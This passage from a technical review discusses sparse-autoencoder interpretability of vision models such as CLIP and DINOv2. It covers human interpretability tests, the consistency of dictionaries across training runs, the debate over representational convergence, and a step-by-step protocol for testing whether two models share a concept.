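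A dense probe on each model's original activations would help to interpret such gaps. If the probes detect dishes equally well in both models, the lower sparse score reflects how DINOv2 arranges the information or how the SAE divides it.

### Chance levels and human interpretability

People can also guess correctly more often for some models than for others. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a common test of how well people understand features. Participants see images that strongly activate a feature and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier reported 83% correct choices for a ResNet-50 and 80% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

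Colin and colleagues repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the feature's range, which provide almost no information about the feature. Participants would be expected to score 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the ResNet and 53.6% on the transformer, presumably because the barely activating images let them rule out one answer. Measured from these baselines, the ResNet's advantage is 23 points and the transformer's is about 26, so the ranking reverses.

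The researchers then designed a test that participants couldn't solve by eliminating wrong answers, and applied it to six vision transformers. They trained a TopK SAE on each model, with 38 active latents and ten times as many latents as activations. To get comparable features, they used the same 559 ImageNet images for every model and selected the three latents that mattered most to an ImageNet classifier on each image. Participants saw images that activate a latent, with heatmaps showing where it fires. Some then clicked where they expected the latent to fire in a new image, and others described the latent in words.

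The click score is 50 when the chosen spot has the image's average activation and 100 when it has the highest. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and image regions where the latent fires, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. The analysis covered 377 participants and about 13,400 responses.

| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
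|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is the same size as the last four models, had more interpretable features than any of them. People were most confident about DINOv2's latents, but they were worst at locating these latents and agreed least about what the latents were.

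Interpretability did not correlate with accuracy on any of the benchmarks that Colin and colleagues examined. It was higher for models whose latents fire in small areas and whose broad categories resemble people's, but with only six models these correlations are tentative. The researchers also chose latents that matter for ImageNet's classes, which may favour ViT-S and ViT-B, because models trained on labelled classes probably arrange their last layers around such categories. DINOv2 may have readable latents for perspective or lighting that are seldom useful for classifying ImageNet images.

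These scores are only indirect evidence of whether two models share a representation. Both models could represent muzzles, one with a latent that covers the whole muzzle and the other with a latent that covers only its edge. People would find the first easier to locate, but a low click score for the second wouldn't mean that its model lacks the concept.

### Variation between training runs

A comparison between models also needs to allow for differences between two SAEs trained on the same model. Suppose a researcher matches CLIP's latents with DINOv2's and finds an average correlation of 0.45. If matching two SAEs trained on CLIP gives an average of 0.95, CLIP and DINOv2 look very different. If it gives only 0.50, most of the apparent difference between the models could come from SAE training.

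The lower figure is realistic. According to Choi and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) showed that dictionaries trained with identical data and settings can differ substantially between random starts. Choi and colleagues suspected that this is partly because errors in the encoder's single-pass estimates distort the dictionary's updates.

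Their method, ConSDL, therefore has no encoder. For each activation x, it keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for the non-negative values a that minimise

½‖x − W_dec a − b_dec‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

In the main experiments, the search starts at zero and takes 30 steps. Each step changes the values to reduce the reconstruction error, subtracts a small amount from all of them, and sets negative ones to zero. The penalty λ leaves the remaining values too small. For example, if x is exactly one atom of length 1 and λ is 0.2, the minimum is at 0.8 instead of 1. ConSDL therefore adjusts the non-zero values again without the penalty before updating the dictionary. The dictionary update has an extra penalty on atoms that are active on the same input and point in similar directions.

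To measure cross-seed consistency, Choi and colleagues trained each SAE three times, changing both the starting weights and the order of the data. They used Hungarian matching to pair the atoms of two runs. Dictionary consistency is the average cosine similarity of the paired atoms, and coefficient consistency is the average correlation between the paired latents' values. The first two columns of the table show scores averaged across CLIP, DINOv2 and two small language models, over nine combinations of dictionary size and L0.

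| SAE design | Dictionary, four models | Coefficients, four models | Coefficients, CLIP | Coefficients, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

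ConSDL scores 0.84 for dictionaries and 0.78 for coefficients, while the six other designs average about 0.71 and 0.57. Matching pursuit comes close to ConSDL on dictionaries but not on coefficients, which matter more for probing because a probe takes the latents' values as input. ConSDL's disadvantage is training time. Its largest CLIP dictionary took about ten times as long per activation to train as a TopK one.

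Consistency also depends heavily on the settings. For TopK on CLIP with 32 active latents, coefficient consistency fell from 0.77 with 3,072 latents to 0.38 with 12,288. ConSDL's consistency fell from 0.81 to 0.56. A comparison between models that uses large, very sparse dictionaries can therefore find only limited agreement.

Comparisons between models have to match latents by their activations instead of their atoms. Choi and colleagues checked whether this changes the results by matching CLIP latents by which of 50,000 ImageNet photographs activate them. ConSDL still ranked first on every measure, and the ranking changed only on dictionary consistency, where iSAE overtook matching pursuit.

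High consistency doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features, since two runs can make the same mistake. In artificial data with 12,288 known atoms, some much more common than others, two matching pursuit dictionaries had a consistency of 0.60 with each other. Their similarity to the true atoms was only 0.19, while random atoms would score about 0.15 after matching. Duplicate atoms can also inflate consistency. Without the penalty on similar atoms, ConSDL's consistency on CLIP was 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 atoms were near-copies. Removing near-copies lowered the score to 0.78, the same as for the full method. Across all the artificial datasets, however, more consistent dictionaries tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.90.

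### Stable scores from unstable features

More consistent dictionaries did not reliably give better sparse probes. ConSDL had the best one-latent score on CLIP, but with five latents on DINOv2 it did worse than five of the six other designs. Matching pursuit had the best five-latent scores on both vision models despite its low coefficient consistency.

A probe needs only one good latent for each concept, so its score can stay the same even if the next training run finds different latents. In the largest TopK dictionaries for CLIP, the one-latent score varied by only about 0.01 between runs, although paired latents had an average correlation of just 0.50. Some of the unstable latents may be ones that no probe selected. Even so, if scores can be nearly equal despite this much variation within one model, they can't establish that two different models use the same features.

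### The dispute over convergence

A broader argument for shared representations uses distances between images instead of single features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between datapoints in increasingly similar ways. For example, a vision model might place a photograph of a zebra closer to one of a horse than to one of a kitchen, and a language model might do the same with written descriptions. The paper proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms.

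Similar distances don't guarantee that a sparse probe will transfer. Rotating a model's activations leaves every distance unchanged, but it can spread a concept from one unit across hundreds. Two models can also have similar distances when one of them lacks a concept. Suppose stripes have their own direction, perpendicular to everything else, which contributes 1% of the average squared distance between photographs. Erasing that direction from one model would barely affect the comparison, but it would make stripes undetectable in that model.

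*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) summarises three objections to the evidence for convergence. In their "Aristotelian view", Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) find that a model's width and depth can inflate similarity measures, and that the remaining similarity is mainly local, meaning that models agree about which images are close neighbours. Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that similar behaviour can come from very different representations. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025) find that models of different kinds of data seem to align only when the data share enough information. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) also examines convergence between kinds of data, at a larger scale.

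A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), shows how width can inflate a score. It compares two tables of dot products between images, K for one model and L for the other. After centring, it computes

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

which is 1 when the tables are proportional. For two sets of unrelated random activations with d dimensions and n images, the expected value is about d / (d + n). With 1,000 images, that is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. Wider models would therefore appear to converge even if they had nothing in common. Shuffling the images in one model reveals this baseline, so a researcher can subtract it. Depth can add a second bias if she compares every pair of layers and reports only the best, because deeper models offer more pairs.

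If the shared structure is mainly local, some concepts, such as "zebra", should be easier to match between models than others, such as "striped". Photographs of zebras are probably close neighbours in most models, but zebras, striped shirts and blinds may be far apart. Finding the same neighbours in two models is therefore weaker evidence that both group striped things together.

Methods that assume the hypothesis also can't independently support it. Dhimoila and colleagues, whose joint training is described in the previous section, state that their framework assumes a form of the hypothesis in which separately trained models recover the same set of concepts.

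### Object dimensions that recur in 162 models

Mahner and colleagues looked for the content that models share without training them to agree. They passed 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories, through 162 vision models, and used each model's penultimate layer. If zᵢ and zⱼ are a model's activations for two photographs, their similarity is

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. They then approximated each model's table of similarities by

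S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension. Two photographs are similar if they have high values on the same dimensions, such as one for animals or one for food.

Every model processed the same photographs, so the columns of different models can be compared directly. For each pair of models, Hungarian matching paired the 50 dimensions one to one. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected against a baseline from shuffled photographs.

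The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model had a median similarity of 0.84. Taking that as the ceiling, the most universal dimension reached 64% of it. Untrained networks, random noise and raw pixels scored near the bottom of the range. Training therefore gives models some shared structure, but even the most widely shared dimension is far from universal. An average of 0.54 could mean a moderate match in every model, or a near-perfect match in two thirds of them and none in the rest.

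People then looked at the top images for 1,059 dimensions. They could not interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Most of the widely shared dimensions grouped photographs by object type, while the interpretable dimensions that few models shared were more often about colour or texture. A concept like "striped" might therefore be less widely shared than "animal". However, the image collection favours this result because it contains 12 examples of every object category and has no similar structure for textures.

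Removing one of the least universal dimensions reduced its model's fit to the similarity table by about as much as removing a widely shared one, and the correlation between universality and importance was 0.01. So two models can share their most readable dimensions and still differ in a large part of their structure.

Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted its average universality, and architecture had no significant effect among models trained on the same labels. In one comparison of networks with the same architecture and images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. Average universality for the groups of tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, but judging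 by the low scores of these networks, which were trained on narrow tasks, models seem to need a broad enough task before they have much in common.

Models with more universal dimensions also predicted brain activity and behaviour better. The correlation was 0.74 for activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, and 0.76 for human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of those judgements and the other half 37%, with chance at 33%. Mahner and colleagues suggest that brains and models pick up the same structure because both learn from the same visual world. Another possible explanation is that all of the models inherit some human priorities, because people chose the objects, the categories and most of the training tasks.

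These dimensions are not the kind of features a sparse probe finds. Fifty per model is too few to give every texture or breed its own dimension, and the method can't separate concepts in superposition. However, the study measured agreement against shuffled images, repeated runs and untrained networks, and these controls would work well for sparse probes too.

### A test of whether two models share a concept

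A test for "striped" in CLIP and DINOv2 could combine these controls with the checks from earlier sections. The researcher would need labelled photographs, split into separate groups for selection, matching and final testing, and a second dataset such as sketches.

1. **Train the dictionaries separately.** She trains at least three SAEs for each model from different random starts, using the same images, dictionary size and range of L0 values. She also trains SAEs on untrained copies of both models. Joint training is unsuitable here because it rewards the agreement she wants to measure.

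2. **Select features in each model alone.** For each dictionary, she uses the selection photographs to choose up to five latents that predict stripes. The choice for CLIP must not depend on DINOv2's activations. A check with dense probes shows whether both models have the information at all.

3. **Match the selected latents.** She pairs them by their correlation on the matching photographs. Two sets of five allow only 120 one-to-one pairings, compared with an astronomical number for two full dictionaries, so a lucky match is less likely. She should also try predicting each latent from all five in the other model, in case one model splits a concept that the other keeps whole.

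4. **Measure agreement within each label.** On the final photographs, she computes the correlation of the paired latents among striped images and among unstriped ones. She does the same for two CLIP dictionaries, two DINOv2 dictionaries and the untrained copies.

The last step gives a scale for the result:

shared fraction = (r_models − r_untrained) / (r_seeds − r_untrained).

r_models is the correlation between CLIP and DINOv2, r_seeds is the average correlation between runs on the same model, and r_untrained is the correlation between the untrained copies. If these were 0.42, 0.60 and 0.10, the shared fraction would be 0.64. A value near 1 would mean that the two models differ no more than two runs on one of them. If r_seeds is barely above r_untrained, the fraction is unstable, and she can't draw a conclusion until she has more consistent dictionaries.

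5. **Repeat the comparison on the second dataset.** She keeps the selected latents and their pairings, and measures their agreement on sketches. If both latents had been responding to grassland, they may still agree with each other, but they should no longer separate striped drawings from unstriped ones.

6. **Change the images.** She edits photographs to remove the stripes and leaves everything else alone. The paired latents should both fall, and by larger amounts on the same photographs. Edits to the background should leave them mostly unchanged.

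7. **Change the models.** She subtracts the selected latents' contributions from each model's activations and runs the remaining layers. In CLIP, she can measure the effect on an image's similarity to the word "striped". For DINOv2, which has no text encoder, she can use a dense stripe probe that she trained on its output beforehand. Subtracting random latents that are equally active provides the comparison.

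The researcher should choose the concepts before seeing any results and report all of them, because a search through 47 textures will probably find a few that match well by luck. The deletion step can also test whether each model uses a shared feature. If subtracting the latents lowers CLIP's similarity to "striped" but doesn't change DINOv2's output, both models contain the feature, but only CLIP has been shown to use it.
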